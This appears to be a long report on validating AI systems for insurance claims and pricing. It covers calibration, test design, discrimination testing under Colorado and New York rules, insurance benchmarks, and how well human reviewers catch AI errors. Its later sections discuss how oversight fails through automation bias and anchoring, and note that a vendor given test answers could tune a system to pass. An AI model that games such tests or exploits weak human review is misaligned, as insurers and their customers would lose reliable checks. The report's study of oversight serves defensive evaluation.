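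Many systems give a confidence figure with each answer, but that figure may be wrong, so it is risky to use it as *p*. If Larkfield took 97% confidence in a denial to mean a 3% chance of error, it could skip a review that was needed. The risk is greater with generative AI, because a chatbot's statement that it is 97% sure is itself generated text and may not reflect how often the chatbot is right.

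To check the system's stated confidence, Larkfield can take a random sample of 300 denials with a stated confidence of 97% and ask experienced handlers to decide them again without seeing the system's answer. If the 97% is accurate, about nine denials should be wrong. If the handlers find 24, the real error rate is about 8% and each review is worth $48, so skipping 1,000 such reviews a month would cost Larkfield $48,000.

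Larkfield has to compare the system's confidence with its accuracy separately for payments and denials. Across all 10,000 claims, the system makes 360 errors, or 3.6%. If it gave every claim a confidence of 96.4%, its confidence would match its overall accuracy, but 10% of its denials would still be wrong. Larkfield would also stop reviewing denials, because 3.6% is below the 4% threshold. A vendor's update can change how well confidence matches accuracy, so Larkfield should repeat the check after each update.

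### What insurers have let their systems do

Allianz, a large German insurer, sets different limits for different claims. Its Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the system uses seven agents. A planner starts the process, and a security agent protects the data. Others check the cover and the weather, look for signs of fraud, and calculate the payment. An audit agent summarises their decisions for a person, who decides whether to pay.

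The agents take less than five minutes to get a claim to the person who does the final check, and Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. It does not report an error rate or how often the person disagrees with the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much the final check adds. A handler who read only the audit agent's summary could easily miss a mistake that the summary repeated. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) described the system as piloted in Australia and referred more cautiously to its "potential" to reduce processing times.

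On Larkfield's figures, a human check on every small payment would cost more than it saved. Allianz gives other reasons for such checks, including trust and fairness, and a cautious start makes sense for a new system. As Allianz gains experience, it could compare the errors that handlers correct with the cost of their time. It already has some of the data for this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that managers' dashboards compare the agents' output with actual outcomes, and that potential rejections go to experienced handlers.

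Allianz goes much further with pet insurance in Germany, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. Software reads the invoices and compares them with the policy, and uncertain cases go to a person. This is closer to Larkfield's answer for payments, but it relies on the software correctly flagging uncertain cases. Allianz reports that simple claims are paid within hours, but does not say how many automated decisions were wrong or how many were refusals.

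Allianz also has a tool for claims handlers, Insurance Copilot, which only makes recommendations. Allianz says the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. It promotes the tool partly as a way to avoid unnecessary payouts. If a tool like this mainly warned about overpayments, handlers might get better at catching wrongful payments but not wrongful denials, which cost four times as much in Larkfield's example.

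Lemonade, an American insurer that automates much of its claims handling, promised in a 2021 blog post never to let AI reject claims automatically, explaining that AI can be unpredictable and biased. However, Mind Matters (2021), a technology news site, quoted the company as saying that its chatbot, AI Jim, could still reject a claim by following preset rules. Before going public, Lemonade had told investors that AI Jim handled about a third of cases from start to finish without human involvement. PYMNTS's *Lemonade and Porch Show AI Is Rewriting Insurance Math* reports that automation now covers "most support and claims interactions", though some of these may not involve decisions.

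A customer whose claim is rejected by a preset rule gets no more human review than one whose claim is rejected by AI. Larkfield's limit should therefore require a person to decide every refusal, whatever technology is involved. Larkfield could make an exception for a simple rule, such as refusing a claim on a policy that ended a year before the crash. It should first test whether the rule is wrong in fewer than about 4% of cases, because even a simple rule fails when the date in the policy record is wrong.

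## Testing a system before it is used

Before launch, the validator has to measure how often a system is wrong, because the fewer mistakes it makes, the more Larkfield can let it do alone. The table lists seven tests for the tool that estimates repair costs from photographs. The cheapest come first, so that a bad tool fails before Larkfield spends much on it.

| Test | What the tool has to do to pass |
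|---|---|
| Written purpose | Staff can tell from one page which claims it covers |
| Data checks | Its inputs contain nothing that Larkfield learns only after the repair starts |
| Claims it has not seen | Its average estimate is within 1% of the repair bills, including in the most recent year |
| Groups | Its average estimate is within 3% for each common type of vehicle and each district |
| Hard and out-of-scope cases | It passes at least 95% of unsuitable claims to a handler |
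| Silent run | It meets the same marks on four weeks of new claims |
| Trial with reviewers | Handlers' final figures are more accurate with the tool than without it |

### Purpose, pass marks and data

The Federal Reserve advises banks to begin with a clear statement of what a model is for. Larkfield's statement might read "estimates the cost of visible damage to cars under ten years old, for a handler who sets the amount". That leaves out motorcycles, hidden damage and payments that no handler sees, so a good test result would not justify using the tool for them. Under the NAIC draft, examiners also ask about each high-risk model's limitations, so an insurer needs a list of them anyway.

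The validator and the system owner should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees a result, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever the tool scored. The marks should depend on what errors cost. With a 2% error allowance, the tool would have passed despite the out-of-date labour rate, which made a typical $4,200 estimate $60 too low, or 1.4%. Even with a 1% allowance, a tool that just passes could be wrong by $420,000 a year on $42 million of claims.

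A common fault in test data is leakage, where the inputs reveal the answer. Many of Larkfield's old photographs may come from garages that had already removed the damaged parts. A tool could learn to price the missing parts, do well in the test, and then fail on photographs from customers' phones. Overlap between training and test data causes a similar problem. If two drivers claim for the same crash and the developer trained the tool on one claim, the other is not a fair test. The validator should also look for gaps, such as large settlements left out as unusual.

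### The right answer to compare with

What the validator should compare the output with depends on the use.

| Use | Compare the output with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Later claims by the customers it priced | The total is right but some groups are badly wrong |
| Reserve | What the insurer finally paid on old claims | The system has the benefit of hindsight |
| Claim decision | Decisions by experts who cannot see the AI's answer | The experts disagree |
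| Generated summary | The source documents | The marker overlooks what the summary left out |

To test prices, the validator could build the model on claims up to 2023 and compare its predictions for 2024 with what customers cost that year. Sorting the cars into ten equal groups by predicted cost helps. If the model predicted $420 a car for the riskiest 20,000 cars and they actually cost $504 each, Larkfield would lose almost $1.7 million on that group. Overcharging safer drivers could make the total look right, but those drivers would have a good reason to leave.

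The validator can back-test reserves by giving the system only the information Larkfield had at the end of 2019 and comparing its estimate with what Larkfield has since paid. One bad year may be bad luck, but five low estimates in a row suggest a bias, because if high and low estimates were equally likely, five misses in the same direction would happen only about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, since one burst of inflation can affect several years. Language models need extra care because the training data of a model trained on text from 2025 may include how prices rose after 2019.

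Larkfield could cheaply use thousands of its handlers' past claims decisions as the answer key, but that would reward the system for copying their mistakes. Suppose handlers got 80 of 1,000 old claims wrong. A system that was right about all 1,000 would score 92%, while one that repeated every mistake would score 100%. If managers had pressed the handlers to keep payments down, the answer key would reflect that pressure too. Appeals would reveal only some of these mistakes.

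Having experts decide the claims again produces a better answer key, but experts also disagree. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities had two pairs of claims experts judge invented claim files independently. The experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of their true-or-false judgments. In one pair, one expert answered "true" 59% of the time and the other 63%, so random answers in those proportions would have matched about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was (0.915 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524), or 0.82, for that pair, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

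Larkfield could have two experts decide each test claim and a third settle any disagreement. It should also mark the claims on which the first two disagreed, because if the system gives the same answer as one of them, that answer is probably not a serious error.

To check a summary, the validator should list the important facts in the source documents before reading what the system wrote. If the list has 12 facts and the summary contains 10 of them, plus a claim that appears nowhere in the documents, the summary has two omissions and one invention.

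Using a second AI to mark the summaries is cheaper, but its own mistakes can outnumber the errors it finds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the AI marker is right about 95% of both the good and the bad ones. It would flag 19 bad summaries and 49 good ones, giving an apparent error rate of 6.8% instead of 2%. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) report that most of the AI markers they tried caught many invented facts but also flagged a lot of text that contained none. People should therefore mark a sample as well.

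### How many cases to check

Suppose the validator checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 being correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The validator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of cases closely approximates this upper limit, so 30 cases without an error only support a rate below about 10%. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

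A test that requires 300 cases with no errors often fails good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the validator could allow up to 12 errors and still be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The same system would then pass about 79% of the time. Someone has to choose between paying for more cases and rejecting more good systems.

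Measuring an error rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. If the validator expects about 10% of refusals to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of cases is:

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02² = 864.4, or 865 after rounding up

At 20 minutes a case and $60 an hour, one expert would cost $17,300 and two would cost $34,600. Halving the margin of error to 1 point would take about four times as many cases.

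Repair estimates need a different calculation because their average error is what matters. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 15% of the bill, testing 300 claims measures the average error to within about 1.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a 1% pass mark. With 2,000 claims the margin is about 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect the wrong labour rate.

All these figures hold only if the cases are random and independent. *InsClaimBench* contains 3,780 claims, but they come from 375 families of near-identical files, so they provide less evidence than 3,780 independent claims would. Larkfield would have the same problem if half its test claims came from one garage.

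### Later periods and groups

A developer usually holds back some claims at random and tests the tool on those. This shows whether the tool can handle claims it has not seen, but not whether it can handle more recent ones, because the held-back claims come from the same months as the training data. The Federal Reserve's guidance also mentions out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period. Larkfield could hold back all the claims from its most recent year. If the estimates are 0.3% too low on the random sample and 3% too low on that year's claims, the tool is already out of date.

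Averages can also hide a failure in one group. Suppose 80 of 2,000 test claims involve electric cars, and the tool gets 20 of those wrong but only 58 of the other 1,920. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, but its error rate for electric cars is 25%. With only 80 cases, the true rate for electric cars could be anywhere from about 16% to 35%, so the validator should test more electric car claims before deciding how to restrict the tool. Real systems can show similar gaps between types of claim. In *InsClaimBench*, the model Kimi K2.6 made the right payout decision on 87% of car claims and 70% of medical claims.

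### Discrimination tests when nobody has recorded race

Larkfield knows where its customers live and what they drive but has not recorded their race, so it would have to estimate race before testing for racial discrimination.

Colorado went furthest towards prescribing a method. The Colorado General Assembly's 2021 law, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (2023) proposed a test for life insurers. It would have required them to estimate people's race from their names and addresses, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG).

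BIFSG starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts it for the first name and the area. In an invented example with only two groups, 40 Black people have a surname for every 60 White people who do. If the first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in that area, the ratio becomes 40 × 2 × 3 to 60, or 240 to 60. The estimated chance that the person is Black is therefore 80%.

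The draft then set out three steps:

1. Compare the approval rates for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for White applicants. The insurer could allow for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and the amount of cover.
2. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant (a *p*-value of 0.05 or more) or is smaller than 5 percentage points. Premiums had a similar test, with a 5% threshold.
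3. Otherwise, model the decisions twice, with and without estimated race. If the weight of an outside data source, such as a credit score, differs between the two models, treat that source as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

The last step makes sense because a credit score whose weight falls when race is added to the model was probably acting partly as a proxy for race. But the draft set no minimum size for the change, and adding a variable to a model nearly always changes the other weights a little. Under a literal reading of the rule, almost every outside data source that reached this step would have failed.

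A small insurer, on the other hand, could stop testing too early. Suppose it refuses 8 of 50 Black applicants (16%) and 45 of 450 White applicants (10%). The gap is 6 percentage points, but the *p*-value is about 0.2, so the draft would require no further testing.

Errors in the race estimates can also hide a gap. Suppose the true refusal rates are again 16% and 10%, but 20% of the people labelled Black are White and 10% of those labelled White are Black. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to refusals, the measured rates are 14.8% and 10.6%, a gap of 4.2 points, which is just under the threshold. Mistakes could also exaggerate a gap, because BIFSG uses addresses and an insurer may refuse more people in some areas whatever their race. The draft did not explain how to allow for either problem. An insurer could check its estimates against a sample of customers who volunteer their race,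 though volunteers may not be typical.

Colorado has never adopted the test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's general rules on outside data from life insurers to car and health insurers. They must keep an inventory of their models with version numbers, monitor drift and describe their discrimination testing, but the regulator has not said what that testing should involve. The division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* dealt with this problem for life insurers. A version reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses all three kinds of insurer from describing the tests until the state adopts standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Their other duties still apply.

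New York's regulator took a more flexible approach in a July 2024 circular letter on pricing and on deciding whom to insure. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) describes its three steps. The insurer first checks whether its system puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. If so, it must find a legitimate explanation or change the system. Even with an explanation, it must look for a less discriminatory method, and repeat that search at least once a year. Insurers may infer missing data with accepted statistical methods instead of collecting it. They should run the assessment before launch, regularly afterwards and after any material change (Mayer Brown, 2024; Alston & Bird, 2024).

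The letter suggests several measures and leaves the thresholds to insurers, according to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024). The same results can look harmless on one measure and alarming on another. If two groups have approval rates of 84% and 90%, the adverse impact ratio is 84 ÷ 90, or 0.93, but the odds ratio for denials is (16 ÷ 84) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or 1.71. Larkfield should choose its measures and thresholds before it sees the results, and report more than one measure.

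### Hard cases and changed facts

A random sample may contain few difficult claims, so the validator has to collect or write some. For the repair tool, these might involve hail damage, a car that is not worth repairing, a photograph of the wrong car or an edited image. The tool should pass many of these claims to a handler. The validator should score the difficult claims separately, because mixing them into the random sample would distort the overall error rate.

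AI can write test cases quickly, but experts need to check them. When Dsouza and colleagues asked insurance professionals to review AI-written underwriting tasks, the professionals accepted only 55% in the first round. Some tasks made sense for one applicant but not for another. After the researchers revised their method, the acceptance rate rose to 88%.

Another useful test is to change one fact in a claim and check that the result changes only when it should. The payment should fall to zero if Larkfield moves the date of a crash to the day after the policy ended, but stay the same if it changes only the driver's name. *InsClaimBench* includes 3,405 pairs of original and altered claims. When the altered fact should have reversed a judgment about eligibility, cause or cover, models that had judged the original claim correctly got the new one wrong 29% to 40% of the time. Models that make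 these errors may be recognising familiar-looking claims without following the facts closely enough.

### A silent run, then a trial with reviewers

In a silent run, the system works on live claims but nobody handling them sees its answers. This can reveal practical problems that don't show up in old data, such as blurred photographs or missing forms. At 40 car claims a working day, a four-week run would give the validator 800 claims. When testing an agent, Larkfield should also record each payment the agent would have made and block it.

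If the tool and the handlers disagree on 80 of the 800 claims, experts should decide those 80 without knowing which answer came from the tool. They should also decide a sample of the other 720, because the tool and the handlers may have made the same mistake.

Finding out what handlers will do once they can see the tool's answers takes a trial of the system and its reviewers together, because the silent run hides those answers from them. The obvious design, showing the tool on a random half of each handler's claims, can make the tool look more helpful than it is, because handlers who have learned to rely on it may do worse on the claims where they don't have it.

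Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of people assisted by algorithms. Only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. More than half the trials were in medicine, but the same problem could easily arise in claims work. Wang and Baiocchi recommend trials in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times.

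Suppose Larkfield tries this for 12 weeks and gets these results:

| Handlers | Average error in the final figure |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 8% |
| Using it for the first time | 5% |
| Used it throughout | 7% |
| Lost it after long use | 10% |

The tool cuts errors by 3 points at first, but 2 points of that benefit disappear as handlers get used to it. Handlers who lose the tool do 2 points worse than those who never had it, which matters if Larkfield ever has to switch it off. A one-week trial would have missed both effects.

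This design gives noisier results than simpler ones, and a company with 20 handlers could detect only large differences. It also requires the tool to stay the same throughout, so Larkfield would have to postpone any update.

### Vendor systems and language models

Larkfield can test a vendor's system without seeing its code by changing one fact at a time in its own claims and checking what affects the answer. It should keep the answers to its test claims private, because a vendor that had them could tune the system to pass. The Federal Reserve's guidance also recommends learning about the vendor's design, development data and results. Colorado lets vendors send documents directly to the regulator on an insurer's behalf.

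Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the validator should run each case several times. In *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (2026), the company Coverage Cat tested AI models on fictional insurance tasks. One older model, DeepSeek V3.2, had three attempts at each of 40 tasks. It passed 22 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 17. GPT-6 Astra passed all 40 every time. If Larkfield used a model with mixed results, two customers with identical claims could get different decisions.

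Larkfield's weekly rerun of a hundred old claims can detect that a vendor has changed something. To decide whether an update is safe, Larkfield needs a larger fixed set, perhaps 500 claims with agreed answers, and has to look at individual results as well as the total. If the old and new versions both get 475 right, the update may still have corrected 20 errors and introduced 20 new ones, possibly all in the same district.

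Some answers change from run to run even without an update. If two runs of the old version differ on 10 claims, and the new version differs from the old on 40, the update probably explains about 30 of those changes. The fixed set of test claims also becomes outdated, so the validator should add recent claims each year and keep some that the developers never see.

The validator also has to retest after changes to the prompt or the tools. When Coverage Cat gave models a more specific answer format, the same Claude Sonnet 5.5 model passed 95 of 96 attempts, up from 64. GLM 5.3 fell from 78 to 72, which could easily be chance. A vendor's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model will perform in Larkfield's workflow.

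### What insurance benchmarks have found

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Three from 2026 come closest to insurers' daily work.

| Benchmark | Published | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and colleagues | February | 300 tasks in business underwriting, 13 models | 30% to 90% correct |
| *InsClaimBench* | October | 3,780 invented claims, six models | Right decision on 74% to 80%; right decision and amount on 48% to 73% |
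| Coverage Cat | November | 48 fictional applications for insurance, 12 models | 52% to 100% passed |

A model that is usually right about individual rules can still make at least one mistake in most claims. The best model in *InsClaimBench* correctly judged about 95.5% of individual rules, such as whether an expense fell under an exclusion. A claim involved about 23 rules on average, and the model got every rule right in 37% of claims, close to the 35% (0.955²³) expected if mistakes were independent. Many of the mistakes did not affect the decision, but an insurer that checked only the final payment would miss them, and they might matter in the next claim.

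The experts who checked a sample of those files made the right payout decision 97% of the time. The comparison favors the experts, because they had the detailed rules while the models had only the claim file. The files were also tidier than real ones, which often contain gaps and contradictions.

Dsouza and colleagues found that two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, invented insurance products in 58% to 66% of the tasks that involved recommending one, even though they could look up the company's guidelines. The success rate of leading models also fell by up to 20% when the researchers counted a task as solved only if the model solved it on every attempt. These models are now more than a year old.

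Newer models do much better on short tasks. Five of the 12 models Coverage Cat tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, passed all 48 applications. But passing 48 tasks only supports an error rate below about 6%, even if the tasks are independent, and these came from just eight templates. AI wrote both the tasks and the answers, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them.

Two larger Chinese benchmarks from 2025 test knowledge and reasoning, and their results differ on specialised models. In *INSEva* (2025), which has 38,704 questions, models built for finance did worse than general ones. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), with 14,430 questions, found domain-specific models better suited to insurance, although current models were still weak at actuarial work. The two benchmarks used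 different questions, and a model trained for finance in general may have little insurance knowledge. Larkfield should not pay extra for a model because a vendor calls it an insurance specialist. It can test specialised and general models on the same few hundred of its own claims and compare the results.

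## How well reviewers catch errors, and what helps them

The case for reviewing Larkfield's denials rested on the assumption that reviewers would catch 60% of errors. If they caught only 20%, each review lost money. In controlled experiments, reviewers have caught from about 20% to 82% of errors, depending on the kind of error and who was checking.

No published controlled trial seems to have had claims adjusters, underwriters, accountants or auditors check the output of current language models. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a prototype for reading medical records in insurance claims, leaves the division of work between the software and expert reviewers to future research. The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields. Much of it comes from artificial checking tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*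 (2026) notes across research on oversight.

### Checking figures taken from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to finance work, which is also one of the largest. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants were asked whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

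| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that breaks the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |

The participants' task was much the same as that of an accounts assistant who checks AI-extracted figures against invoices. But they were online workers paid £1.95 for the task, and an accountant would probably do better on the definitions. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not understand the accounting rules for bought-in electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, a false-override rate of 79%.

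A single catch rate is therefore of little use without the mix of errors behind it. Suppose 300 of Larkfield's 500 wrong recommendations contain a mistyped figure, 100 use a figure from the wrong place and 100 misapply a rule. Reviewers with the catch rates in the table would correct 354 of them, or 71%. If instead 300 misapply a rule and the other two types account for 100 each, they would correct 252, or 50%. Software can find many mistyped figures, so as systems improve, reviewers may be left mostly with the errors they are worst at catching.

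Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer changes, so they left more errors in place but also changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). Extra steps seem to discourage both good and bad overrides. Larkfield should therefore make it easy to overturn a denial, because a wrongful denial costs $2,000, and harder to refuse a recommended payment, because that is how wrongful denials arise.

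A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. Sceptics also changed more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. An insurer might therefore avoid choosing its reviewers only from staff who volunteered for the pilot, since they may be more enthusiastic about AI.

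### Lending, hiring and auditing

A system's bias can influence reviewers even when they often reject its advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict who would do well, and asked the professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well the people they chose had performed.

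About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women and Germans. The generic system shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

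The researchers had warned people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Neither the warning nor the explanation prevented the shift. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is further reason for Larkfield to test the totals for each group.

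The professionals often went against the system, however. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the system. The applicants and loans were part of a game, and a bank employee with a real loan file would have more information, but the result suggests that reviewers don't simply trust or distrust a system.

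In an earlier experiment, auditors also underused good advice. They proposed smaller corrections to a company's estimate when the evidence against it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist (Commerford and colleagues, *Man Versus Machine*, 2022).

### Experts checking familiar work

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers, who mark work for a living, would spot a wrong mark. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers received one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. For some, the work deserved 8, and for the others it deserved 2. A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could check the mark by counting the correct answers. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had.

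When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the right answer, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The study's regression estimates that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. If claims handlers behave in the same way, they will be slower to correct an AI system that underpays or refuses claims than one that overpays. Underpayments and refusals would cost Larkfield's customers more, and only those customers are likely to complain about them.

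*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate on 79.7% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those with a wrong one. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they missed more than half the errors.

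Other evidence on experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, and the mammogram result shows that professional skill doesn't always prevent the bias. Still, the survey's findings suggest that Larkfield's handlers could do better than the online workers in the emissions study.

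All these experiments differ from claims work in another way, which is how often the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | Closeness to insurance and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 | Close to checking figures for the accounts, but with no accountants |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No single right answer | Real bankers, invented loans |
| Goulas and colleagues | The only one each teacher saw | Like correcting a payment, but in schools |
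| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 12 of 40 | Like judging damage from photographs, but in medicine |

In Larkfield's original example, 5% of recommendations are wrong. Reviewers in these experiments met an error in every second or third case, which gave them plenty of reason to stay alert, so their catch rates may well be higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary claims work.

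### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A handler may follow wrong advice, for example by paying for an old dent that the tool priced as new damage. A handler may also miss something because the tool did not mention it, such as a bent frame behind a bumper that the tool marked as the only damage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and in claims these are often the answers that most need checking.

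People who start from a given figure adjust it too little, an effect known as anchoring. The teachers started three points from the right mark, and those who thought an AI had given a harsh mark closed only about half of that gap. If Larkfield's tool recommended $4,600 for damage worth $6,200, a handler who closed the same share of the gap would settle the claim for about $850 too little. Larkfield's records would show an override, which a manager might count as a success.

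Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. A Larkfield handler who reviews 20 claims a day will see about one error a day if 5% of the recommendations are wrong. If the developers cut the error rate to 0.5%, the handler will see one every two weeks, and could accept every recommendation unread and be right 99.5% of the time.

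Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. According to the article, a company might rationally respond by accepting occasional failures, or even by choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged. A cheaper option for Larkfield is to stop sending handlers the claims that are almost certainly right, so that errors make up more of what they see.

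Time pressure makes anchoring worse, according to research that Beck and colleagues cite. It also changes how people approach the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who enjoyed the task more looked for the AI's weak spots or concentrated on borderline cases.

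A reviewer may also be less accurate than the system. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it made little use of its better answers.

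Suppose Larkfield's system is wrong on 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, a handler working alone would be wrong on 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 1,400 claims, with the handler right on 450 and the system right on 950. A handler who always trusted their own judgment would double the number of errors, from 500 to 1,000. To be useful, the handler needs either information the system lacks, such as what the customer said on the phone, or the ability to tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes.

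In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as claims work does. Results varied a good deal, and people with AI still usually did better than people without it. But an insurer cannot assume that adding a handler to an accurate system makes it more accurate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several fields, treats the errors people introduce as a risk that good oversight has to reduce.

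### Does a weak check do harm?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the person who approved it takes the blame, rather than the managers who chose the tool or the vendor who built it.

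This could happen at Larkfield. The validator reports that 10% of the system's denials are wrong, and the head of claims replies that handlers will check them all. Nobody would have approved the system without that promise. But if handlers catch 60% of the 200 wrongful denials each month, the other 80 still reach customers under a handler's name.

Human oversight sometimes works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed results, but notes that operators have caught automated errors and that researchers know some of the conditions that help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that call workers were more likely to override risk scores when the system had miscalculated them, because the workers had other information to draw on. Removing the reviewers would leave the system's flaws in place, and all 200 wrongful denials would reach Larkfield's customers.

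That reply succeeds only where someone has measured how well the reviewers perform. Green proposes a rule close to this, under which an agency would have to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Larkfield could follow the same rule by not relying on a catch rate in its approval papers unless it has measured that rate. It would also have to compare the 80 remaining errors with the number handlers would make if they decided the claims without the system. If they would wrongly refuse only 50, the system leads to more errors even with review, and Larkfield should not use it.

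### Judging before seeing the system's answer

A handler who writes down an amount before seeing the tool's estimate cannot anchor on that estimate, and can then compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted advice, including deciding first. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Staff complaints about such a step would therefore not show that it had failed.

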